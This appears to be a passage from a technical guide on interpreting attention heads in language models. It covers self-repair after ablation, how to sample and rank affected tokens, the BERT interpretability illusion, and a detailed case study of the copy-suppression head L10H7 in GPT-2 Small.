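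L0H2 is one head in one tiny model, but partial erasure seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers write on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two layers write vectors of equal length, this removes a fifth of the earlier layer's output. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The comparison covers whole layers, so it can't show which heads lose their output, but it is a reason to be more cautious about attributions in Llama or Gemma than in GPT-2.

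Even without erasure in this strict sense, contributions to a logit largely cancel. Oskin added up the attributions of single neurons and single attention channels in 18 models, and those against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. A head's attribution of +1 therefore can't simply be read as one logit of the final prediction, since many other components may have pushed the other way.

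### Self-repair on ordinary text

Removing a head can also change what later components do. Researchers first noticed this in the indirect object task, where removing the heads that copy the right name left GPT-2 Small still able to produce it. Rushing and Nanda asked whether the same happens on ordinary text. Their "direct effect", DE, is the attribution to the correct next token, and they define

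self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit under ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own attribution. If no later component reacts, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits and its replacement contributes nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

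They applied resample ablation to single heads in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-7B, and Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B (Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile). For most of these models, they used a million tokens. Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged its self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest.

In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. Choosing tokens by direct effect may exaggerate self-repair, because it favours tokens where the direct effect is larger than the total effect. But self-repair also appeared in Pythia-1B when effects were averaged over all million tokens. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely between heads, even within one layer.

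The repair differed even more between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, were repaired on average, but at single tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. Where it exceeded the head's contribution, the correct logit rose after the ablation. L23H1 and L20H14 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

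Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this for circuit analysis, where the goal is to find which heads matter. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so losing a fraction of each score only affects borderline cases. The loss is a bigger problem when ranking tokens for a single head, because if repair removes a tenth of the effect at one token and all of it at another, their order can reverse.

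### What does the repairing

Some of the repair comes from the final division by S. If removing a head shrinks the final vector, S falls to S′, and all the remaining contributions count for more. For a head with nothing after it except the final rescaling, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 12, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Ablation tends to shrink the final vector because the output of a head with a high direct effect usually points the same way as the outputs of the other components that predict the token. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the top tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

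Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped the percentage at each token between 0 and 100 before averaging, because uncapped averages ran into the thousands of percent. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise share. In one place they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

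The figure may also overstate how much normalization protects the prediction. In the example, a competing token's logit rises from 11 to 11.22, so the correct token's lead falls from 1 to 0.51, a drop of almost the full 0.5 that the head had contributed. Loss depends on such leads, so this kind of repair probably distorts a ranking by loss less than a ranking by logit.

A second mechanism is that later neurons stop erasing a head's output when the head is removed. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the head's attribution is x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons do much of this. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of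 L30H8 in over 40% of cases. Which neurons help most varies with the text. When they ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

Later attention heads can also compensate for removed ones. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small and compared every later head's contribution to the name prediction before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the repair is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all the later heads. L10H7 and L11H10, two heads that lower the scores of tokens the model is about to copy, had less to suppress once the copying heads were gone, and they accounted for 39% of the repair.

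Other heads that had contributed little before the ablation began to promote the right name after it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three copying heads changed a name margin of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for them. Removing a backup head from the intact model has almost no effect. The size of this single-head effect scored 0.60 at distinguishing backup heads from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The growth in each head's effect after the copying heads were removed scored 0.94.

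A backup head could thus rank low on both lists for a text where it matters a good deal. Sampling a broad range of text reduces this risk somewhat. Rushing and Nanda observed the supposed backup heads copying names on more general text without any ablation, so a ranking over web text can detect them in contexts where no earlier head has already copied the name.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components were already opposing the head in the intact model, and that ablation only removes the signal they were opposing. They gradually varied the signal in one or two key neurons from its normal value to its value on a statement with the opposite truth value. A component that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump, while one that was already opposing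 the signal should change linearly. Of 81 later directions in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. On the name task, seven of ten heads also changed linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector the way deleting it does, and the two percentages have different denominators. Their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from components they had picked for writing words such as "true" and "false". Their explanation fits L10H7 and the erasing neurons well, but it's less clear whether all backup heads work this way.

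The amount of repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair by source. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. They then compared Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The 410M model recovered all of this and gained about 0.05 logits more, while the 12B model still lost 0.38.

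This is partly because the small model had more suppression to release, 1.1 logits in the intact run compared with 0.2 in the large one. The large model still had useful backups, since holding them at their original outputs made the damage about 0.30 logits worse. These results come from removing several heads at once on one task, so the figures may not carry over to single heads on web text. Still, repair is strongest in models of the size that researchers study most, which is awkward for this line of work. In Pythia-1.4B, removing heads with a combined attribution of 0.76 logits slightly raised the name margin.

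### Using the two lists together

Ranking by attribution is better for finding which tokens a late head pushes up or down, because it isn't affected by later layers compensating for the head's removal, and splitting it by source position shows where the push came from. Ranking by total effect is right for finding what the model would lose without the head, and for most early heads only total effect is useful. Attribution adds almost no compute to the intact run, so it makes sense to calculate both and look at the tokens where they disagree.

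| Attribution | Total effect | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head promotes the token itself, and later layers don't make up for its loss | Read these contexts first |
| High | Low | Erasure, self-repair, a constant output, or a token the model already predicts with confidence | Subtract the head's average output; compare later components' attributions before and after the ablation |
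| Low | High | The head supplies information that later components use, or the replacement vector misleads them | Hold later heads at their intact outputs one at a time; try another replacement |
| Negative | Positive | The head lowers the token's logit directly but helps through later layers, or lowers its competitors by more | Measure the direct effect on the loss |

The second row needs the most care because erasure and backup give the same pair of numbers. If a later head was already cancelling the output in the intact run, the low total effect is accurate, because the head added little to that prediction. If a backup took over only after the ablation, the head did contribute, and the total effect understates it. The attributions of later components in the intact run distinguish the two cases. An eraser already has a negative attribution in that run, while a backup's attribution is close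 to zero and becomes positive only after the head is ablated.

Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalization while ablating or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the final vector most. Freezing the normalization removes one known source of repair, and comparing the frozen and unfrozen scores at a token shows how much of the disagreement was due to normalization.

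## Ranking the tokens and reading the most affected contexts

We can score a head on a million tokens, but a person can carefully read perhaps a hundred of the contexts. The reader's description of the head depends heavily on which contexts they read, and a good choice of contexts depends on how the head's effects are spread over the text.

### A few large effects and many small ones

McDougall and colleagues measured how much removing attention head L10H7 raised the loss on completions from OpenWebText, where a completion is one token predicted from the text before it. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. L10H7 also harmed almost as many completions as it helped. If it helped about 50% of completions, the rest of its loss-reducing effect was spread over the other 45%, and the average effect in the top 5% was about nine times as large.

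"Half of the effect" needs a definition when a head both helps and harms. Let dᵢ be the ablation effect at token i, and add up the positive and negative effects separately:

total help H = Σ dᵢ over tokens with dᵢ > 0

total harm G = Σ |dᵢ| over tokens with dᵢ < 0

net effect = H − G

If H is 100 nats and G is 80, the net effect is 20 nats, so a group of tokens with 50 nats of help has half of the total help but 250% of the net effect. "Loss-reducing effect" most naturally means H, and shares of H are easier to interpret because they lie between 0 and 100%.

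The near balance of help and harm surprised McDougall and colleagues, who then found frequent harm in most heads of layers 9 to 11. Even a useful head should do harm fairly often, so the number of tokens it harms is a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose a head raises the probability of one token from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.6 is exactly right. In 60% of such cases that token comes next, and the head has lowered the loss by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 nats. In the other 40% it has raised the loss by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 nats. On average, the head lowers the loss by 0.02 nats.

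### Which tokens to read

A hypothetical head shows how much the selection rule matters. In a sample of a million tokens, it lowers the loss by 4 nats at each of 1,000 tokens inside web addresses, by 0.1 nats at each of 40,000 tokens inside quotations, and by an average of 0.005 nats at 400,000 other tokens. These reductions total 4,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 10,000 nats.

| Selection rule | Web addresses | Quotations | Everything else |
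|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 tokens | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random draw from the top 5% | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| Draw weighted by effect | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Random draw from all tokens | 0.1% | 4% | 95.9% |

The head has its largest effects on the top 20 tokens, and the pattern is usually easy to see there, but these tokens don't show how typical that pattern is. A reader of this list would conclude that the head deals with web addresses and would not learn about quotations. Even a head that does almost nothing has a top 20, so the list needs a minimum effect size. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies a similar minimum to features, which are directions in a model's activations found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. It describes each feature from its ten highest-activating sentences, but only if the strongest activation passes a threshold. For one of its two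 models, the experimenters sampled 2,000 features to get about 250 that passed.

McDougall and colleagues instead sampled at random from the top 5%, which lets them estimate what share of the tokens in that band fit a description. In their sample, 80% fitted copy suppression, judged by three conditions on the head's input, attention and output. The band accounts for half of the head's total help, so the tokens that fit account for roughly 40% of the total, assuming their effects are average for the band. The sample doesn't cover the other half. For the invented head, a random sample from the top 5% would include few web addresses, because they make up only 2% of the band.

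A draw weighted by effect picks token i with probability dᵢ / H. The chance that a drawn token fits a description is then the sum of dᵢ over all tokens that fit, divided by H, which is the share of total help the description covers. With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimated share is at most 5 percentage points. Weighting by effect is the best single rule for finding what makes up a head's helpful effect, but a few very large effects can dominate the sample, especially if they come from one repeated passage.

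Sampling from every percentile shows where a description stops fitting the head's behavior. McDougall and colleagues sorted all completions into 100 equal groups by the effect of removing L10H7, then tested a version of the head that kept only their proposed mechanism. Measured by absolute change in loss, this version preserved 73.3% of the head's effect in the group where removing the head raised the loss most, but only 45% overall. A description based on the most affected completions can thus fit them much better than the rest. Percentile sampling requires a lot of reading because most groups contain effects too small to interpret one at a time.

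Some evidence suggests that a wider sample leads to better descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had a language model describe sparse-autoencoder features from different sets of examples. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations, or on a fixed number of examples from each quantile, scored significantly higher than those based on the top examples alone. The number of examples mattered less. Going from 10 to 60 raised the three scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, where a random description scored 0.51. The examples were ranked by a feature's activation rather than by the effect of ablating a head, but the reason for the improvement probably applies to heads too, since a describer who sees only extreme cases has to guess at the ordinary ones.

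The sample should also include the tokens whose prediction the head harms most, because they can test a description based on the tokens it helps. An induction head, for example, should do most harm where a passage repeats an earlier phrase and then departs from it. If the bottom of its list is full of such departures, one mechanism explains both ends of the list, but if it contains something unrelated, the description is incomplete. The harmed tokens are less useful as a starting point, because a push towards a wrong token is hard to recognise until the reader has some idea of what the head tends to predict.

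A reasonable mixture for a first look at a head is 20 tokens from the top of the ranking, 50 drawn by weight, 20 from the bottom, and a few from each tenth.

### Turning a description into a test

A description such as "the head helps inside quotations" is too loose to test, because two readers could disagree about which tokens it covers. The remedy is to write conditions that a program can check. For the invented head, the condition could be that the current paragraph contains an opening quotation mark that has not yet been closed. The program then labels every token in a fresh sample, from documents that nobody read while writing the description. Let cᵢ be 1 if token i meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Two shares follow:

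share of tokens = Σ cᵢ / N

share of total help = Σ cᵢdᵢ / H, summing over tokens with dᵢ > 0

Suppose the condition holds for 60,000 of a million new tokens, including the 40,000 that the head helps by 0.1 nats. It then covers 80% of the tokens in the top 5%, 40% of the total help and 6% of all tokens. Reporting only the 80% would make the description seem much more complete than it is.

The condition holds for 80% of the top band, against a base rate of 6% in the corpus, so it is about 13 times as common in the top band. Without the base rate, a condition like "the document contains a capital letter" could look informative because it might hold for 99% of the top band, even though it would also hold for 99% of everything else. The reverse check is how often the head helps where the condition holds. It helps noticeably at only two thirds of the 60,000 tokens inside quotations, so the condition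 is still too broad. Comparing those tokens with the other third may show what the condition is missing.

A base rate has to measure the same thing as the figure it is compared with. McDougall and colleagues tested a simplified account of where L10H7 attends on 6,000 completions and examined the 57 where applying it changed the model's predictions most. The head attended most to a capitalised word in 39 of these, a proportion they describe as far above the base rate in natural language. But a head that often attends to names would also do so on many completions where the simplified account works well. A better comparison would be how often L10H7 attends most to a capitalised word in the other 5,943 completions.

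Researchers increasingly use language models to write and check descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this carefully, using separate articles for writing and testing, about 500,000 tokens each. One model writes the description after seeing up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of a feature's nonzero activations. A different model then has to tell up to 50 active examples from 50 random inactive ones. In a harder version, the inactive examples come from places where a similar feature is active, so a vague description that fits both features fails. For a head, the equivalent harder examples would be tokens that loosely fit the description, or tokens where a related head has a large effect.

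*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews a widely used automatic check in which one model reads a description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. In the original study (Bills et al., 2023), only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Even a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. Conditions written in code avoid this problem, but they can't express every pattern. For example, a human or a language model would still need to label whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

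### Averaging by category

Averaging by category compares the average effect in categories chosen in advance, so it doesn't require reading individual contexts. The earlier figures from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* are an example. The researchers removed only the 20 dimensions that carry a position signal written by five heads in the second and third layers of GPT-2 Small. Loss rose by 0.0117 nats overall, 0.016 nats on the first pieces of words, and 0.028 nats inside numbers, while later pieces of words became slightly easier to predict.

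The overall figure is small, but two controls make it credible. Removing the same 20 dimensions from other second-layer heads raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011. The researchers conclude that the signal helps the model move forward through a sequence, to the next word or number, rather than complete words that the tokenizer has split.

The category with the largest average rise may account for only a small part of the total. If 3% of tokens were inside numbers, they would contribute 0.03 × 0.028, or 0.0008 nats, which is about 7% of the overall rise. Most of the rest would come from the first pieces of words because there are so many of them. A table of category averages therefore needs a column for each category's share of tokens.

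Category averages use every token, so they avoid the risk of picking unusual examples, and they allow direct comparisons between heads. Someone has to choose the categories first, so it works well to find them by reading the most affected contexts and then measure them by averaging over fresh text.

The same researchers also describe a misleading average. They compared each head's output with a prediction based on its average attention. When they averaged over all occurrences of each word, L6H2's output was unusually far from the prediction for the names of months (p = 0.00014), but individual occurrences of months differed little from other words (p = 0.75). A small, consistent offset can stand out in an average even if it has no noticeable effect at any single token. Reading a few tokens from each category is a quick way to catch this.

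### Repeated text and noisy scores

Web text is full of repeated passages, such as cookie notices, copyright lines and navigation menus. If a head helps with a phrase in one of these, copies of that phrase can fill the top of the list. Filtering out near-duplicate documents, as OpenWebText does, only partly solves this, because a phrase can also repeat within a page. For L8H3 in GPT-2 Small, *Attention Mean Fields* listed seven contexts where the head's output departed furthest from the prediction, and two of them seem to be neighbouring lines of one list of dates. Both fit the proposed description of L8H3 as a head for parallel and enumerated structures, but together they count as only one piece of evidence.

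When reading the contexts, it helps to keep only the highest-ranked token from each document and to drop contexts whose last ten or so tokens match one already on the list. Removing every repeat would distort the shares, though, because repeated text is part of the corpus and a head may really be useful there. It is better to report how many different documents the matching tokens come from and to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents. A simpler check is to split the documents in half and compare the results. *Attention Mean Fields* did this with its ranking of all 144 heads, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.999. Lists of individual tokens will be much less stable, because each token is a single observation, but the share of help in each category should be similar in the two halves.

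The random draws in resample ablation add noise to the scores, and ranking makes this worse because tokens whose draws happened to inflate their scores move towards the top. Suppose a head has no real effect at any of a million tokens, and the random replacement adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The largest score would still be about 0.49 nats. Averaging 16 draws per token cuts the standard deviation to 0.025 nats and the largest score to about 0.12 nats, but takes 16 times the compute.

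It takes less compute to rank the tokens on one set of draws and then score the top few thousand again on a new set. Effects due to luck shrink towards zero the second time, so only the new scores should go into the results. This protects against false examples, but it still misses tokens whose first draws understated their effect. Mean ablation doesn't have this noise, which is one more reason to prefer it as a default.

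Little published work measures this noise for single heads. The closest evidence comes from *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which replaced function words with newline characters and measured the change in the model's predictions. Repeat runs with 5 to 100 samples gave average effects that differed by up to a factor of two. If averages can vary that much, the ranking of individual tokens is likely to vary more.

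### When each corpus suggests a different role

The top of a list can be misleading if it comes from one corpus, even when the text is clean and the scores are exact. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 entries for a whole sentence, and they ranked sentences by the value of a single entry, which they call a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

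To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew the corpus but not how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
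|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. The 14% is a useful base rate for any ranked list, since it is how often two people find a pattern in sentences that have no underlying one. Annotators also varied a lot, with the most cautious reporting about 0.6 patterns per set and the least cautious 1.6.

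Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between corpora. A few unusual sentences appear on many top-ten lists. In the Quora set, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them.

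Some patterns did hold across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. The same check works for a head's ablation effects. If a description is right, the share of tokens that fit it should rise steadily towards the top of the ranking in every corpus with enough such tokens.

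Ranking by ablation effect gives some protection against the illusion, because a token ranks high for a head only if removing the head changes the model's prediction there. A sentence can have a high value for a neuron even if the model doesn't use that value. The ranking still depends on the corpus, though. A head that helps with both web addresses and quotations would look like a web-address head on forum posts and a quotation head on novels. Both descriptions would be true but incomplete, so conflicting lists don't prove either one wrong.

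Applying the condition from one corpus to another can distinguish these cases. Suppose the quotation condition comes from novels and the second corpus is code with occasional quoted prose in its comments. If the head still helps at the few quoted tokens, it does have a role in quotations, which are just rare in code. If it has no effect there, the description probably captured something else about novels, such as dialogue, and needs rewriting before measuring how much of the head's effect it covers.

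## A head that suppresses copying in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues used head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small to test how completely one description can account for a head's behavior on ordinary text. They released the study in 2023 and revised it in 2024, so it is old for this field, and the model is small. But it is one of the few studies in which researchers read the most affected completions, described the head based on them, and then measured how much of the head's effect that description explains.

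### What the most affected completions have in common

The standard example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". The layers before L10H7 predict that the next word is a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit of that word, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues found many cases like this among the OpenWebText completions where removing the head raised the loss most:

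| End of the text so far | Word the head suppresses | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess | Adobe | passwords |
| tourist area in Beijing. A university in | Beijing | Northeastern |
| successfully stopped cocaine and | cocaine | alcohol |

The researchers named this behaviour copy suppression and described it in three steps. First, earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text (prior copying). The head then attends to the earlier occurrence of that word (attention). Finally, the head writes a vector that lowers that word's logit (suppression).

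Suppressing a likely word can lower the average loss even though the word is sometimes right. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.5, and the head lowers its logit by 2. The probability of "love" falls to 0.12, and every other token becomes 1.76 times as likely. If the next token is not "love", the loss falls by 0.57 nats. If it is "love", the loss rises by 1.43 nats. The head lowers the average loss if "love" comes next less than 28% of the time, so it helps when the earlier layers copy with too much confidence.

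To find out how common the pattern was, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the top 5% of completions, the band that accounts for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

1. Just before L10H7, the model's ten most likely next tokens included one that already appeared in the text.
2. That earlier token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
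3. That token was also one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

The first condition uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the running sum partway through the model to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. All three conditions held for 80% of the sampled completions.

The first condition is easy to meet on its own, because common words such as "the" are often both in the text and among the likely next tokens. The third condition is very strict for an arbitrary token, since ten tokens make up only 0.02% of the vocabulary. But once the head attends to a token, its weights almost guarantee that most tokens meet this condition, so the label mainly tests whether L10H7 attends to a word that the model is about to copy. McDougall and colleagues don't report how many completions outside the top 5% meet the conditions, as a share of the total, so there is no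 base rate to compare with the 80%.

### How large the head's effect is

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head's direct path to the logits separately from the paths through later layers. Ablating the direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102 nats, from about 3.03, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016 nats. They therefore focused the rest of the investigation on the direct path.

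A footnote in the study puts the direct effects of ten of the twelve heads in L10H7's layer, including L10H7, above 0.05 nats, about five times the 0.0102 nats reported above. The smaller number is more credible because it labels an actual measurement, on a chart that spans only 0.014 nats and could not fit an effect of 0.05. A missing zero in the footnote would explain the difference, since 0.0102 is above 0.005, but that is a guess.

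The head's average effect, counting both help and harm, is 0.0102 nats, so the head makes the correct token about 1% more likely in the geometric mean.

About half of the indirect effect involves L11H10, a second copy-suppressing head in the final layer. When L10H7 lowers the logit of a copied word, L11H10 suppresses that word less. Ablating the indirect paths removes L10H7's output from L11H10's input but leaves it in the final vector, so both heads suppress the word at full strength and the model lowers its logit too far. When McDougall and colleagues kept the connection between the two heads and ablated only the other indirect paths, loss rose by 0.0008 nats instead of 0.0016, so some of the apparent indirect effect comes from this double suppression.

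### Checking the mechanism against the weights

A description drawn from sampled text might fit only the kinds of text in the sample. The head's weights don't depend on the text, so McDougall and colleagues also used them to test the mechanism on every token in the vocabulary, without any text.

To represent each token inside the model, the researchers first computed its "effective embedding", which is the output of the first MLP when it receives only the token's embedding. The raw embedding is a poor choice in GPT-2 Small because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, and the first MLP does much of the conversion of a token's embedding into a form later layers can use. Deleting the raw embedding from the running sum after that MLP even lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, on 3,000 OpenWebText documents.

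The output test asks what the head would write if it attended only to one token. If e is the token's effective embedding, the head adds these logits, apart from the final rescaling:

W_U · W_OV · e

A copy-suppressing head should lower the logit of the token it attends to more than almost any other logit. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. For 98.86%, it was in the bottom 5% of the resulting logits.

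The result largely carries over to real text. In 78.24% of the cases where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token in OpenWebText, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The main exceptions in the weights were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". An earlier "the" in a passage hardly makes "the" more likely to come next, so there is little copying to suppress.

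The attention test asks which tokens the head would attend to if the model were predicting a particular word. If u is the unembedding vector of the predicted word, the matching score with a token in the text is

u · W_QK · e

For 95.72% of words, the highest-scoring word in the entire vocabulary was the word itself. So when the model predicts "love", the head attends to occurrences of "love" in the text.

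L10H7 responds to what the model predicts, and doesn't simply match similar vectors. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so the head could have been matching vectors, which would make it attend to earlier copies of the current word rather than of the predicted one. But when McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with embeddings on both sides, the matching word's median rank dropped from first to around 70th. L3H0, a head known to look for duplicates of the current word, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for embeddings and about 1,900 for unembeddings.

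The attention test simplifies what happens on real text, where the vector at a word also contains information from its context. In each of the most affected completions, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, which received an average attention of 0.21. When the researchers kept only the part of these tokens' vectors along the effective embedding, attention fell by a median of 0.09. Keeping only the part of the query along the predicted word's direction also lowered attention in many cases. Something else in the running sum therefore helps direct the head's attention. The researchers don't know what it represents, but it tends to matter in the same places as the prediction, which makes a separate function less likely.

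### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weight tests show that L10H7 can suppress copying, but they don't show how much of its effect on web text comes from doing so. McDougall and colleagues measured this by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression and checking how close the model's predictions stayed to the original ones. They call the method copy suppression-preserving ablation. It works as follows at each position:

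1. Split the head's output into one contribution from each earlier token S. The contribution v_S is the attention weight on S times what the head writes when it attends there.
2. Use the logit lens to rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicts each of them as the next token. Keep the contributions from the top 5% and replace the rest with their averages.
3. Reduce each remaining contribution to the part that lies along its own token's unembedding direction. Keep that part only if it lowers the token's logit.
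4. Use the result in place of the head's direct contribution to the final vector, and compute the new next-token probabilities.

With û_S as the unembedding vector of token S, scaled to length 1, step 3 keeps

min(0, v_S · û_S) · û_S

For example, suppose the unembedding direction of "love" is (1, 0) in a two-dimensional model. If attending to "love" makes the head write (−3, 1), step 3 keeps only (−3, 0). If the head writes (2, 1), step 3 keeps nothing, because the head is promoting "love".

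The final score compares this ablation with ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Let D_CSPA be the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions under the preserving ablation, and D_MA the average under mean ablation. Then

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

The score is 100% if the preserved part reproduces the intact predictions exactly, and 0% if it does no better than removing the head. If mean ablation gave an average divergence of 0.10 and the preserving ablation gave 0.02, the score would be 80%.

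| Version of the test on L10H7 | KL divergence explained |
|---|---|
| Restrict only which tokens contribute (step 2) | 95.2% |
| Restrict only what each token contributes (step 3) | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of completions most affected by mean ablation | 88.1% |

The overall result is 76.9%, and most of the missing effect comes from step 3, which removes 18.9 percentage points by itself, compared with 4.8 for step 2. So the tokens that matter for L10H7's effect are nearly always ones the model strongly predicts, but the head does more than lower the logits of those exact tokens.

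### Suppressing related forms of a word

Step 3 probably removes some suppression of other forms of the same word. In 42% of the pairs of positions that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those pairs, the most suppressed token was a related form of the attended one, according to rules they wrote covering capital letters, leading spaces, plurals, shared roots and different ways of splitting a word into tokens.

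In one article, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". In another, it attended to "Wrap" at the start of a recipe step and suppressed "wrapping" later in the sentence, where the text continued with "sealing". It also attended to "keley", the second half of a "Berkeley" that the tokenizer had split, and suppressed the single token " Berkeley".

If these pairs come from the same sample as the 78.24% figure, the attended token was the most suppressed token in about 36% of all pairs, and a related form was the most suppressed in about 38%. The attended token itself was therefore the most suppressed in only about half of the cases that fit the broader pattern.

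Related forms of a word have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one partly suppresses the other. But their average cosine similarity in these cases was 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues don't think this overlap explains the whole effect. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" is a better description of the algorithm. That name is slightly broader than the evidence supports, because their rules cover only forms of the same word, not pairs like "car" and "vehicle".

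### Why the share falls to 45% for absolute loss

McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with loss instead of KL divergence. Copy suppression explained 82% of the net change in loss, but only 45% of the absolute change. Three invented tokens show how the two figures can differ so much:

| | Change in loss, head mean-ablated | Change in loss, copy suppression preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | +1.00 | +0.20 |
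| Token B | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Token C | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Net total | +1.00 | +0.17 |
| Total ignoring signs | 1.60 | 0.73 |

The preserved mechanism explains most of the effect at A and almost nothing at B or C. The leftover errors at B and C have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the net total, so the score is 83%. If we ignore signs, the errors can't cancel and the score drops to 54%.

L10H7 seems to behave similarly. Copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit to the model, but often fails to predict the head's effect on the correct token at a given position in the text. McDougall and colleagues attribute this to the many completions where the head is not very useful.

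Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Step 2 keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts, so the preserving ablation removes small changes to the logits of unlikely tokens. These changes can affect loss much more than KL divergence, and some may be incidental to the head's function. Still, quoting 76.9% as the share of L10H7's behaviour that we understand would be misleading without also giving the 45%.

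### How demanding the test is

The preserving ablation should give a low score to heads that don't suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small. L10H7 had the highest score, but many other heads scored above 50%. One likely reason is that late heads often attend to words the model already expects, so keeping the contributions from those words preserves much of what these heads do, whatever their function.

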